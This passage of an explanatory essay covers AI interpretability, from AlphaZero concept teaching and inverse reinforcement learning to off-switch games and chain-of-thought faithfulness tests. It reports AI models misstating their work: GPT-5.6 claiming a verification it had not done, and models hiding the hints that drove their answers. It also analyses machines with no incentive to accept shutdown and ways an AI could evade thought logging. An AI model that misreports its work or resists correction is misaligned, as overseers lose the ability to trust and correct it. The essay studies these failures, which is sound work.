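Many directions satisfy this inequality, so the researchers choose the one whose entries have the smallest total size. This pushes most of the entries to zero, so the concept depends on relatively few of the network's units. In practice, the inequality needs some margin, because a list of all zeros would otherwise be chosen. If the plan's purpose was to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They also compare the preferred continuation with several rejected ones that branch off at different moves, which makes it less likely that *v* fits only by chance.

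Many of the resulting directions stand for ideas that players already know, or fit only a single position. To find the useful ones, the researchers tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn them. For each concept, they used a version that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Versions trained this way improved much more than versions trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Because the learner was an earlier version of the same program, passing the test is only weak evidence that a person could learn the concept.

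The researchers tested for novelty by checking whether they could rebuild a concept's direction more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games or from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept only concepts for which AlphaZero's games always gave the more accurate result, which removed 27.1% of those remaining. The test measures what grandmasters have played, and they may know ideas that they rarely use. AlphaZero's network also processed both sets of games, and it may be better at detecting differences that matter in its own games.

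### Four grandmasters

All four players were current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

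| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Schut and colleagues report that the fourth player gained 6 points, but the counts give a gain of about 9. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

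The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which the researchers report as statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that average 0.85 imply one of roughly 0.3 or more across the thirteen concepts. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

A bigger problem is that the study describes no comparison group of players who took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's moves in between. The puzzles were divided randomly between the two sets, with only four per concept, so the second set may have been easier. The players may also have learned just to look for strange moves, rather than learning the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it less likely with champions, who already look for unobvious moves. They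 could have tested it by showing another group AlphaZero's play in random positions, as they did with the AI students. They describe the result as a proof of concept, which seems right. Because they selected concepts for being teachable, we also can't infer from the result how much of what AlphaZero knows is beyond human players.

### Did they learn AlphaZero's reasons?

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further up the board to g5, where Black could attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to e3. By then Black's pawn has moved, which leaves the Black king exposed. In the continuation that AlphaZero calculated, White soon gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and comes out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

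The final test measured prediction, the first of the three grades of understanding. It required more than copying, because the positions were new to the players, but a player with a good feel for the sort of moves AlphaZero makes could pass without knowing why it makes them.

Some evidence suggests that the players also understood the purpose of particular moves. In a second puzzle based on the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move. The grandmaster explained that it stops a Black knight from reaching a strong square, protects a pawn and prepares an advance that is "not natural". This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

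Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. They say the concept involves exploiting the opponent's weaknesses and often improving the placement of one's pieces, but that would fit a great deal of good chess. The grandmaster could apparently see what favoured each move without being able to say what concept connected them. That may be enough to play well, since people follow rules of grammar that they can't state.

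Explaining AlphaZero's choice requires knowing whether the concept influenced it. The inequalities show only that a direction correlates with the continuations AlphaZero chose. Showing that the direction influenced those choices would take an intervention like the one on the Othello model. AlphaZero's choices also depend on its search, which examines a large number of continuations. The study is therefore better evidence that the grandmasters learned to find AlphaZero's kind of move than that they learned its reasons.

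The concepts AlphaZero discovered may not be very alien. Schut and colleagues found that they often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that break the usual human rules. For example, AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of the pieces than human players do, and shifts play more readily between the two sides of the board.

### New words for machines and people

Schut and colleagues used puzzles to teach the concepts without describing them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will need new words for machine concepts, and that machines will need new words for human ones. Its premise is that people and machines sort the world differently, even where the same label seems to fit both. In 2017, for example, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was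 positive or negative. That name can lead people to assume that the unit responds to what they call sentiment, while a new word would remind them to look for differences between the two.

Words also make concepts easier to use. Chess players use terms such as "fork" and "pin" to discuss each other's games, which would take far longer without them. Hewitt and colleagues think that words that stay in use are general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. They want interpretability research to explain networks at the same level, between a list of every computation and a broad statement such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material".

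Hewitt and colleagues grant that English may already be able to describe any concept, if necessary at length, but they argue that long descriptions are too clumsy to think and talk with. Without the word "house" we would have to describe a house every time, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for new words, but it doesn't support the title of their paper. If a long description is enough to explain a concept, people can understand it with their existing vocabulary, and a new word only makes the concept more convenient to use. Having the word doesn't guarantee understanding either, as Hewitt and colleagues recognise and as "gloobish" showed.

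They also reject the view that larger models will come to share all our concepts. They argue that superhuman systems will widen the gap, because these systems will do things that, by definition, we don't know how to do. But a system can beat people by applying familiar ideas faster, as early chess programs did, so we have to check case by case whether its concepts are new.

Hewitt and colleagues teach new words to Gemma, one of Google's language models. A language model represents each item in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a word with its own embedding, use it in prompts that are paired with a better and a worse answer, and adjust the embedding until the model favours the better one. They change nothing else, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word isn't in the prompt.

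The first two new words each communicate a human concept to the machine. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma to "ensure" that an answer was between 400 and 600 words long, or between 600 and 1,000, it never did so in their tests. When they replaced "ensure" with the first new word, many more answers had the right length. The second word stood for variety. To test it, they asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9 repeatedly and calculated how likely it was to hit a number fixed in advance. Ten random guesses would include that number 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7, and its chance was only about 20% even after a hundred guesses. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more.

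The third word was meant to convey a concept from the machine to people. Gemma wrote several answers to each instruction and scored them, and Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense. When asked for one that was extremely not "good", it refused on the grounds that cooking with hazardous ingredients was dangerous. Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 for answers requested as extremely "good" and 3.2 for those requested as extremely not "good".

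A reader of these answers learns that Gemma gives higher scores to rich language and lower scores to refusals, a real but modest discovery. But Gemma itself produced the scores that confirmed the word's meaning, and the experiment did not measure whether a person who had seen the word in use could predict those scores. Hewitt and colleagues also say that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness.

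*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) extends the method. It starts from the idea that a word's meaning is fixed by the contexts where it occurs, and trains new embeddings on answers that display a concept. The training answers averaged about 1,500 words for a word meaning "long", roughly twice the model's usual length, and 90 words for one meaning "short". Length is a useful place to start because anyone can count words, but people already had the concept, so controlling it doesn't show that they can learn one from a machine.

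### A model that teaches its user

A grandmaster who studied AlphaZero's continuations couldn't ask what was wrong with a different move. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against the program and see how it responds. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should teach people about itself. In agentic interpretability, the model infers what the user knows and misunderstands over a long conversation, and uses this to help her understand the model better. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers examine the model's internals.

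One proposal describes a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, and design puzzles just beyond what she can manage alone. She could ask questions, and the program would use her mistakes to decide what to explain next. This comes closer to mutual understanding than the puzzle study did, because each side can discover when the other has misunderstood. The proposal offers only hypothetical examples and has not been tested in experiments.

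This approach requires a cooperative model. In their abstract, Kim and colleagues call the approach less suitable for high-stakes situations involving models that might be deceptive, and they recommend inspective methods for those. They argued in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and that people should use this period to catch up. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 had claimed to have verified an equation when it knew it had not. One such incident doesn't make everything models teach worthless, but people need to be able to check what they learn from them.

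A model that knows what a user finds confusing can explain it to her, but a deceptive model could use the same knowledge to choose the false explanation she is least likely to question.

Kim and colleagues suggest talking with a model while changing its internal activations, as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers could see and alter. This might expose some lies, but only if methods for inspecting the model let researchers understand its activations well enough to notice a contradiction.

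A model can teach honestly and still be wrong about itself. Kim and colleagues write that models "do not know why they behave as they do", and compare them to native speakers who can't explain their own grammar. They therefore propose checking what the model teaches by testing the student, for instance by asking her to predict which answers the model will rate highly. The grandmasters' final puzzles also tested prediction.

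### How chess differs from goals and reasons

The grandmasters knew from the start that AlphaZero's moves were meant to win, or at least draw. Only its methods were unfamiliar, and the grandmasters could check its ideas without trusting it. If the queen sacrifice were unsound, Black would have a good reply, and another strong program could find it. For the unexplained deaths, death rates in other towns could provide a similar check. There is no equivalent for Gemma's concept of a good answer. Someone could learn to predict its scores perfectly and still have no evidence that the answers were any good.

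Because chess has an agreed measure of success, a player can also benefit from AlphaZero's move while being wrong about why AlphaZero chose it. The exposed king justifies the move to g5, whatever computation produced it, and a grandmaster who understands this justifying reason can use it in later games. An overseer usually needs the motivating reason as well, meaning the reason the system acted on. Suppose GPT-5.6 had deleted the three virtual machines its user named. The deletion would have been justified whether it chose them because the user named them or because they were the first three it found, but in the second case it could delete the wrong machines for the next user.

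## How can one agent work out another's goals?

A person trying to explain why GPT-5.6 deleted the wrong machines has much the same problem as a program trying to work out which files its user wants to keep. Both have to infer a goal from what the other does. Computer scientists have mostly studied how a machine can interpret a person, but the same mathematics applies when a person interprets a machine.

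Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's goals from its behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. An algorithm then looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and infers the reward function. A reward function is a way of writing down someone's goals, including how much of one goal she would give up for another. Using one doesn't require believing that people carry such scores in their heads.

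### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose a man walks to the station every morning and takes the 8:20 train. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes three obstacles to inferring his reward function. First, a constant reward, which gives every action the same score, fits his behaviour because a man who doesn't care what happens loses nothing by walking to the station. Second, doubling all the scores doesn't change which action is best. Third, the same walk may be the best choice under two different goals, such as getting to his office and having breakfast at the café next door to it.

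A constant reward fits any behaviour, so it is useless as an explanation. Early methods excluded it by choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Doubling the scores is harmless because it doesn't change the order of the man's preferences. To tell whether his goal is the office or the café, an observer has to see him in different circumstances, such as a week when the café is closed.

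More observation in the same circumstances may not help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions can fit the data equally well even when the data are unlimited. This is often harmless because, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, an interpreter doesn't need to identify a unique reward if all the plausible ones lead to the same outcome in the intended application. Someone who only wants to know when the man will leave the house can ignore the café. But a taxi driver who has to guess his destination after the café moves across town can't ignore it. Developers face the same problem as the driver when they release a model into situations their tests did not cover.

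### The man who keeps missing his train

So far the observer has assumed that the man is good at getting what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They treat behaviour as the result of applying a planner to a reward:

*π* = *p*(*R*)

An observer sees only an agent's policy, *π*, and has to infer both its reward function, *R*, and its planner, *p*. The planner covers everything that turns wants into actions, including foresight, habits and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

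Suppose the walk to the station takes the man twelve minutes. He could leave at 8:05 and catch the 8:20, but he nearly always leaves at 8:10 and misses it. At least four explanations fit this behavior.

| His goal | How he turns it into action |
|---|---|
| To catch the train | He tries to, but he thinks the walk takes nine minutes |
| To miss the train | He chooses the best way to miss it |
| To catch the train | He always does whatever serves his goal worst |
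| None | He leaves at 8:10 out of habit, and would do so whatever he wanted |

A perfectly rational man who wants to miss a train acts just like a perfectly anti-rational man who wants to catch it. Armstrong and Mindermann generalise this using planners, which turn rewards into behaviour. For every planner *p*, they define an opposite planner −*p* that treats any reward as *p* would treat its negative. Applying −*p* to −*R* reverses the reward *R* twice, so it produces the same behaviour as applying *p* to *R*.

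More evidence rules out some explanations. If the man runs for the train and swears when the doors close, he is probably not a rational person trying to miss it. Most people would say that he wants to catch it and misjudges the walk. But he would act the same way if he wanted to miss the train, always acted against his own wishes, and misjudged the walk. He would even say, if asked, that he had hoped to catch it. The two explanations match in every possible situation, so no amount of observation can distinguish them.

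We can't work out whether the man wants to catch the train or miss it by choosing the simpler explanation, because the ordinary explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the two using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A program for the ordinary explanation needs only two extra minus signs to become a program for its opposite.

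The explanation from habit is among the simplest. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the man's behaviour, and "he does what he does and wants nothing" adds little to that. A sensible explanation also has to specify his biases, which takes more information than one might expect. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account would have to include the size of that difference.

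An explanation from habit can be as simple as one that attributes a goal. Attributing a goal often makes behaviour much easier to describe, which is the main attraction of the intentional stance. But if the shortest program that predicts the man's behaviour represents the train as something to reach, someone who explains it by habit can use the same program and call the whole thing a habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove only some of these claims. An explanation's complexity depends on the programming language it is written in, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. Their proof assumes a language that can express a few basic operations briefly, which is a reasonable assumption. They call the claim that sensible explanations are more complex a conjecture and support it with informal arguments.

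### Assumptions that break the tie

The definition of a goal helps rule out some explanations of behaviour. If a goal is an outcome that behaviour is reliably organised to bring about, then a man who sets an alarm, runs for the train and swears as the doors close has the goal of catching it. Saying that he wants to miss the train and is acting against that wish misdescribes him. Davidson's principle of charity leads to the same conclusion, because under it an interpreter assumes that people mostly act sensibly on what they want.

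In practice, it is still unclear whether the man wants to catch the train but misjudges how long the walk takes, or knows how long it takes and values five more minutes in bed more than his chance of catching the train. A helpful assistant would wake him earlier in the first case and leave him alone in the second.

Many methods assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they make mistakes at random and make costly mistakes less often. The probability of an action *a* is then proportional to

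exp(*Q*(*a*)/*β*),

where *Q*(*a*) is how good the action is by the person's own standards and *β* measures how erratic she is. If the man leaves at 8:10 on nine mornings out of ten, leaving late is nine times as likely as leaving early. The assistant concludes that he values leaving late more, by *β* × ln 9, or about 2.2*β*. Every further missed train makes it more confident that he would rather stay in bed. If he actually misjudges the walk, it is becoming more confident in a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues showing that repeated, systematic errors mislead this kind of inference.

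The assistant would reach a different answer if it made other assumptions. It could assume that people tend to underestimate journey times, or that someone who swears on the platform has made a mistake rather than accepted a risk. If it also assumed that people act more in line with their goals once they have accurate information, it could test its explanation by telling the man that the walk takes twelve minutes. If he starts leaving at 8:05, the problem was probably a false belief.

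Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Their theorem shows that an observer can't derive them from behaviour alone. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. But the agreement is limited. Their paper cites a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and experiments in which people from one culture disagreed about which choice was rational. Developers who build such assumptions into an assistant therefore have to decide whose assumptions to use.

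A language model has also read many stories about people who miss trains by accident. Under the theorem, those stories are more behaviour, and treating them as honest and accurate is another assumption. That assumption is probably good in most cases, and tests of how well models understand people can show where it fails.

People have less to go on when they interpret a machine than when they interpret another person. Someone who has misjudged a walk can easily recognise that mistake in a neighbour, but she has never made GPT-5.6's mistake of deleting a home folder while trying to create a temporary one. Models typically make different mistakes from people, so assumptions that work well for neighbours may fail for models.

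### Machines that can ask

A person can help a machine work out her goals. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell recommends designing machines around what he calls assistance games. The machine's only objective is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from her behaviour. Unlike in standard inverse reinforcement learning, where the person acts as if nobody were watching, she knows that the machine is learning from her, so she can choose actions that teach it.

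In an example from slides on the Future of Life Institute's website (2019), a woman values staples at 51 cents each and paperclips at 49 cents. She can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. A machine then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. If she makes two staples, worth $1.02 to her, the machine infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each, she gives up two cents, but the machine infers that she values them almost equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. This is a small case of mutual understanding, because she has to anticipate how the machine will interpret her choice.

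The machine can also ask before it acts. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a machine three options. It can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Let *U* be the plan's value to the person, which the machine doesn't know. If she allows the plan exactly when *U* is at least zero, asking is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E means expected value. Deciding without her is worth max(E[*U*], 0), which can't be larger. Asking is strictly better if the machine thinks the plan could either help or harm her.

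Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, repeats an example of Russell's in which a machine called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Rob should ask unless the interruption would reduce that value by more than 8.

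The argument depends on Alice's answer being connected to what she wants. If lightning might strike Rob and switch it off, Rob would have no reason to wait and see, because it would learn nothing about the hotel from the lightning.

Uncertainty about the owner's preferences might not have saved Davidov's photographs. By its own account, the program was wrong about a folder, and a program that is certain a folder is empty has little reason to ask before deleting it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a machine that knew someone's preferences perfectly could do something disastrous if it lacked a fact that she knew.

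### When the machine is wrong about the person

Suppose Rob is more confident and thinks that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking without asking is now worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Neth supposes that Alice's answer is sometimes misleading, because Rob mishears her or she lies or deceives herself. If this happens more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking. With the original numbers, asking would still be worthwhile at an error rate of 30%. So a small chance of misunderstanding can give a machine that thinks it knows someone well a good reason, given what it believes, to stop consulting her.

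Rob would lose nothing by hearing Alice's answer if it remained free to ignore it, but above that error rate it would book regardless of her answer. Neth calls this "cold comfort". The outcome then depends on whether Rob's initial confidence is justified. Assistance games were supposed to spare developers from having to specify people's preferences correctly. Neth argues that developers would instead have to give the machine the right initial beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

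Sometimes a machine should ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that if a person makes mistakes and the machine has a correct model of her, the best policy based on inferring her preferences does better than obeying every order. However, a machine whose model leaves out something the person cares about will obey too little. If Rob takes account of price and location but Alice also cares about noise, her refusals will look like errors. Including irrelevant considerations makes the machine more obedient, so Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of a more complex model. They add that, under one method of estimating preferences, the machine should nearly always follow a person's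 first order. If its estimates often favor disobeying first orders, its model is probably missing something, and it should obey.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single sign error can make a machine harmful. The machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52*θ*, where *θ* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option gains 2 or loses 50. Only the person knows *θ*. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, in which case the machine calculates that the risky option is worth 2 or 54. Both numbers are greater than 1, so nothing the person tells it about *θ* would change its choice, and it has no reason to obey an order to shut down. The faulty machine causes the loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, which is an average loss of 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so she would be better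 off without the machine whatever she does.

The faulty machine is uncertain about *θ* but certain about the formula, and uncertainty leads a machine to accept correction only on the things it is uncertain about. Carey finds that adding a hard-wired shutdown command makes the game worth playing again, with an expected value of 0.9. The problem returns if the machine can avoid the situations in which the command works.

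The machine may also misjudge what the person has seen. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine in an assistance game will respect shutdown requests under four conditions, including that it knows what the person has observed. Without that knowledge, it may not be able to tell whether she wants to stop it because she has noticed a fault or because she has missed something. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the original off-switch game to cases where the person and the machine see different things, and cites earlier work in which a machine had an incentive to tamper with what the person saw.

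A machine can also change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they really like the products.

These results concern idealised agents. Current language models are not built as assistance games, and Neth points out that nothing in their architecture obviously corresponds to maximising expected value. The results still help identify which conditions must hold for a machine's uncertainty to make it safe to correct.

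### What looking inside can add

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent's internal workings might reveal a goal that its behaviour leaves open. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that will lose only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. The two goals are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

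Suppose Alice is a program whose code we can read, and there are two versions of her. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. We can easily see that their goals differ, as long as the variable labelled "chance of winning" does represent that. A neural network's activations have no labels, so anyone interpreting them first has to work out what they represent.

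In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes a research programme for doing this. He argues that researchers should describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. This requires identifying how concepts are combined, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or a rule against it. It also requires identifying the system's attitude to a proposition, because a system that represents a certain group being refused loans may believe that this happens or may be aiming for it.

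Chalmers compares three versions of radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter starts from behaviour. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to work out from them what Karl believes, wants and means. Chalmers suggests starting from the computational facts about an AI system, including its structure, parameters, activations and history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings. Developers can know nearly all of these computational facts, though nobody will ever know all the physical facts about a real person.

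Interpreters need a theory of what makes an internal state represent something to infer a system's beliefs and goals from its computations. Chalmers finds two main ideas in existing theories. The first, information, is that a state represents whatever it reliably varies with. The second, use, is that a state represents something if it guides behaviour directed at that thing. The standard account of desire is based on use. Roughly, a system wants an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true.

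This suggests how looking inside could help with the man and his train. If an observer could find out independently that he believed the walk took nine minutes, then his leaving at 8:10 would suggest that he wanted to catch the 8:20 rather than miss it. Once the observer knows his beliefs, they can infer much more about his goals from his behaviour. They still have to assume that people act to get what they want, given their beliefs. Chalmers thinks this assumption may be part of what it means to have beliefs and desires.

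### Logging a system's beliefs and goals

Chalmers sets researchers the challenge of thought logging, which means building a second system that records the most relevant of an AI system's attitudes as they change. His own example is about chess. For the program that deleted Davidov's photographs, a log might have looked like this:

- Goal: the folder has its new name.
- Judgement, with probability 0.97: the destination folder is empty.
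- Goal: the destination folder is gone.
- Action: run the delete command.

He would also like logs to record which attitudes led to which others. Here, a link from the judgement to the second goal would be evidence that the program deleted the folder because it judged the folder empty, and not because it clears the destination before every rename.

In 2025 no method could produce such a log, but Chalmers reviews several that might contribute. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect a particular proposition from a network's activations. This worked for the positions of pieces in the Othello model, where researchers could check the probe against the real board. One group has combined probes for names and countries to extract simple propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy. But a conventional probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and training it requires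 knowing when the proposition is true. It is also unclear how to extend the method from beliefs to goals, and researchers have nothing like the Othello board to check a model's goals against. They could train a model to pursue a known goal and test whether a method finds it, though a goal that arises by accident may be harder to find.

Another method locates a fact within a network and edits it. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But the edit didn't work in reverse. When asked about a tower in Rome, the model did not name the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed the tower was in Rome could do both.

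Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended. They are small networks that re-express a model's activations so that only a few units are active at a time, and researchers try to work out what each unit stands for. In 2024 Anthropic applied one with 34 million units to its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model's responses constantly mentioned the bridge. Another unit was active when the model was sycophantic. Chalmers warns that this unit may not represent a goal or even a concept, because it is possible to flatter people without having the concept of flattery.

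Chalmers names several deeper obstacles. A system may have infinitely many beliefs, so a log has to select the important ones. Philosophers have no complete theory of representation, and on most theories a state's content depends partly on the system's surroundings, which examining its internals would not reveal. Some of the system's thoughts may be impossible to express in human language, in which case the log would need new notation. A sophisticated AI system could also find ways to evade the logging. Chalmers expects the programme to take decades and considers it a useful safety tool but not a guarantee.

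A chain of thought looks a little like a thought log, since it is written in sentences and sometimes includes goals and probabilities. Chalmers cautions that a chain of thought often leaves out or misstates what led to the model's answer.

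## Do an AI system's stated reasons match what drives it?

People often sincerely give the wrong reasons for their own choices. In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and his colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had picked it, but in a few trials used sleight of hand to give them the other one. People usually missed the switch and explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Some mentioned a feature, such as earrings, that only the face in their hand had.

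Psychologists call this choice blindness. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) cite it as one of many situations in which people invent an account of their own mental processes. They think people can still observe some of their thinking, mostly the slow, step-by-step kind. For example, someone can report the steps of a long division but not how she recognised her neighbour's face.

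People misreport their reasons too, so it would be unfair to expect perfect faithfulness from an AI system. But people are practiced at correcting for this in each other. If a friend says he took a job for the challenge, those who know him can guess how much the salary mattered. People have far less experience of what influences a language model's behavior, and its chain of thought is often their main evidence.

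### Planting a reason

To test whether a stated reason is faithful, researchers need to know the real one, so they supply it themselves. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model now answers B, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought would include the hint as a reason for the answer.

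Anthropic ran such tests with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39% of the time. The texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so the models were not just saving space. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

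Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful. The results depended heavily on the kind of hint and the scoring method. Young mainly scored the answers by asking another model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the chain of thought depended on the hint. His second method counted any text containing certain phrases, such as "professor believes", as acknowledging the hint, and passed the remaining texts to a panel of three models.

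| What the hint told the model | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question's data gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
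| Someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two results for the professor differ so much because mentioning a hint is easier than acknowledging its influence. A model can write that a professor favours B, say that it will work the problem out itself, and then argue for B. The text mentions the professor but presents the argument as the reason for the answer. An overseer who searched chains of thought for the word "professor" would find nearly every case but could still be wrong about why the model chose its answer.

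The 35.5% acknowledgment rate for the first hint is probably too low. Models sometimes change their answer when anything about the question changes, and Young's method counts every switch to the suggested answer as an effect of the hint. When he only moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, without adding text, 186 of 5,976 answers switched to it. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row also had nothing to do with the hint, the models acknowledged the hint in about half of the remaining cases. This correction makes much less difference for hints that changed thousands of answers.

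DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 74.8% in Young's test, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and that the model may have been updated. A faithfulness rate therefore describes a model under particular test conditions, and Young's higher figures don't prove that models became more honest between 2025 and 2026.

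Users often see only the final answer, which is even less informative. By a rough count of key phrases, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their answers. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged them in 93% of its chains of thought but none of its answers. Young thinks this suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. But the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so leaving out the hint doesn't show that they were suppressing it.

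Models also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in ordinary use. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then say yes again when the rivers are swapped, and support each answer with a different argument. Something other than the arguments, perhaps a tendency to say yes, must have determined at least one of the answers. Models trained to reason at length did this less, but still did it.

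An overseer can also misread a chain of thought that gives the true reason. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines tasks that required a model to stay faithful to a source text. On one set of sources, Claude Sonnet argued in 65.1% of its chains of thought that the source was misinformation, and then departed from it. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, more often discussed how the document was organised and never mentioned that it was changing the content. Claude's stated reason may well have been its real one. But someone who saw the reasoning and not the original instruction would think the model was responsibly checking facts, and wouldn't know that it had abandoned the task.

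### How a reason can go unstated without deceit

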